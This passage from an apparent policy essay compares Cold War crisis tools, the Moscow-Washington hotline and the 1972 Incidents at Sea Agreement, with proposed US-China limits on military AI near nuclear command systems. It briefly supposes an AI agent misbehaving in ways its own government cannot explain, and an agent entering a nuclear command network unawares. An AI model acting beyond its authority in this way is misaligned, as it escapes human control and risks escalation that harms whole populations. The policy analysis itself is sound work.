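During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be ready to read. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which began working that August. It used a pair of teleprinters, not the "red telephone" of popular memory, and gave each side a written text to translate and consider.

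Moscow and Washington first made serious use of the hotline during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. Soviet ships were watching the area when the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Johnson's message guarded against the kind of misreading described in the fourth link, though nobody can prove that Moscow would otherwise have mistaken the flight for an American attack on Egypt.

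The hotline's later record was less encouraging. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide and left Moscow to find out for itself, because the alert was meant as a warning. By later Soviet accounts, members of the Politburo were puzzled and decided not to respond. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter publicly called this false, since the leader who had supposedly invited them was dead.

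The hotline thus worked best when one side had a true, reassuring explanation and wanted the other to know it. It didn't help when leaders wanted the rival to worry or were disguising a decision of their own. An AI channel would have the same limits, and leaders using it might also lack the facts. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, but a president asked about a misbehaving AI agent may not know what it is doing or who started it. An honest "we are still investigating" gives the other side much less to rely on.

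### Rules for close encounters

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and aircraft flew low over ships' decks. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing an American aircraft carrier.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It set rules for their navies without requiring either government to give up weapons or patrols. Each side was barred from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other's ships. Ships operating close together had to signal their intentions, and officers from both navies met each year to review complaints.

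Serious incidents became less common after the agreement, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a quiet success. Large American and Soviet fleets mostly kept to its rules when they faced each other in the eastern Mediterranean in October 1973. Relations had also improved in the early 1970s, so the decline in incidents can't be credited to the agreement alone. But the navies kept using it after relations worsened again, which suggests that they found it useful in itself.

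The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not settle where an escalation threshold lay. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through waters in the Black Sea that Moscow claimed as its own, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The crews on both sides knew how to avoid a collision, but their governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there.

A similar agreement for uncrewed vessels looks feasible if it covers behaviour the other side can observe. A captain can tell whether a boat has turned away or answered the radio, but not whether its software is set to fire without permission, which made such settings poor signals in RAND's wargame. The 1972 agreement left out submerged submarines, so it offers no model for underwater drones that might hunt missile submarines.

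Rules of this kind work only if both militaries want to avoid close encounters. The United States and China adopted rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft in 2014, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the entire decade before. China blamed American surveillance near its coast. If China uses risky flying to discourage that surveillance, rules that make the surveillance safer would work against its aim.

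### Proposals for limits near nuclear command

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, two experts from a long-running US-China dialogue, made more detailed proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the September summit. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* summarises their proposals.

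Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the term to justify different degrees of autonomy.

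The rule on nuclear command systems that Sisson and Jiang propose goes further than the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi promised to control their own nuclear decisions. The rule would limit what one country's AI may do to the other country, which would give each side information about the other's threshold. It is also easy to state, and both governments have an interest in it.

Sisson's version of the rule would permit a human to order such an attack, so it guards against accidental escalation better than against inadvertent escalation. An agent may also enter a nuclear command system without recognising it as one. For the rule to work, each side would have to keep its agents away from a wider set of military networks, or tell the other side which ones to avoid.

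Jiang's hotline is meant for a cyber exchange in which one side's defensive software reacts to suspicious activity and the other side mistakes the reaction for an attack. A call would come too late to stop the first exchange, but it might stop a retaliatory strike ordered an hour later, which is the more dangerous decision. The Stockholm researcher Lora Saalman gives a reason to act soon. Although both countries agree on human control, she notes signs that they are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

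### Unanswered calls and unverifiable promises

A channel between Washington and Beijing may fail because nobody answers. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and the American crew landed on Hainan. The US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by telephone for hours, although the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The defence ministry said Washington had not created a suitable atmosphere.

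Refusing to talk was a way for Beijing to show displeasure. Some Chinese officials also argue that crisis channels make it safer for the United States to operate near China. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine contact between working-level officials might help, because a call about a minor fault carries less political meaning than one between defence ministers. The best precedent is the annual naval meetings under the 1972 agreement. But a dispute can interrupt even routine contact. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

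Notification can also expose a weakness. If B tells A that one of its own shore batteries mistakes survey equipment for missile launchers, A learns how to provoke a false alarm or perhaps how to disguise a real launcher. B can reduce this risk by reporting what happened without explaining why, as the 1971 nuclear agreement allowed, but A would then have less reason to believe that the shooting was a mistake.

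Outsiders cannot check most promises about software. Foreign observers would struggle to distinguish an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds from one who weighs each of them, and engineers can change a system's permissions overnight. Inspectors would have to see the code, the operators' training and the orders in force, which no major military is likely to allow. This is a strong objection to relying on another state's promise of "human control" to limit what it does. The objection is weaker for rules about visible conduct, since a ship's crew can see a breach, and it hardly applies to a hotline.

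The largest gap concerns attacks on AI systems. The 2021 paper, the Lima statement and the announcements of 2026 do not identify any such attack that either government would treat as an act of war. The closest American statements cover severe cyberattacks in general. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but a rival can learn little from that promise about when China would answer sabotage with conventional force.

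Both governments may prefer not to reveal which data centres matter most. They could still declare a narrower limit without naming a building, such as that they will treat sabotage of any system used for nuclear warning as an attack on nuclear forces. A state planning to slow a rival's AI project would then have a reason to find out what else runs in the same data centre.
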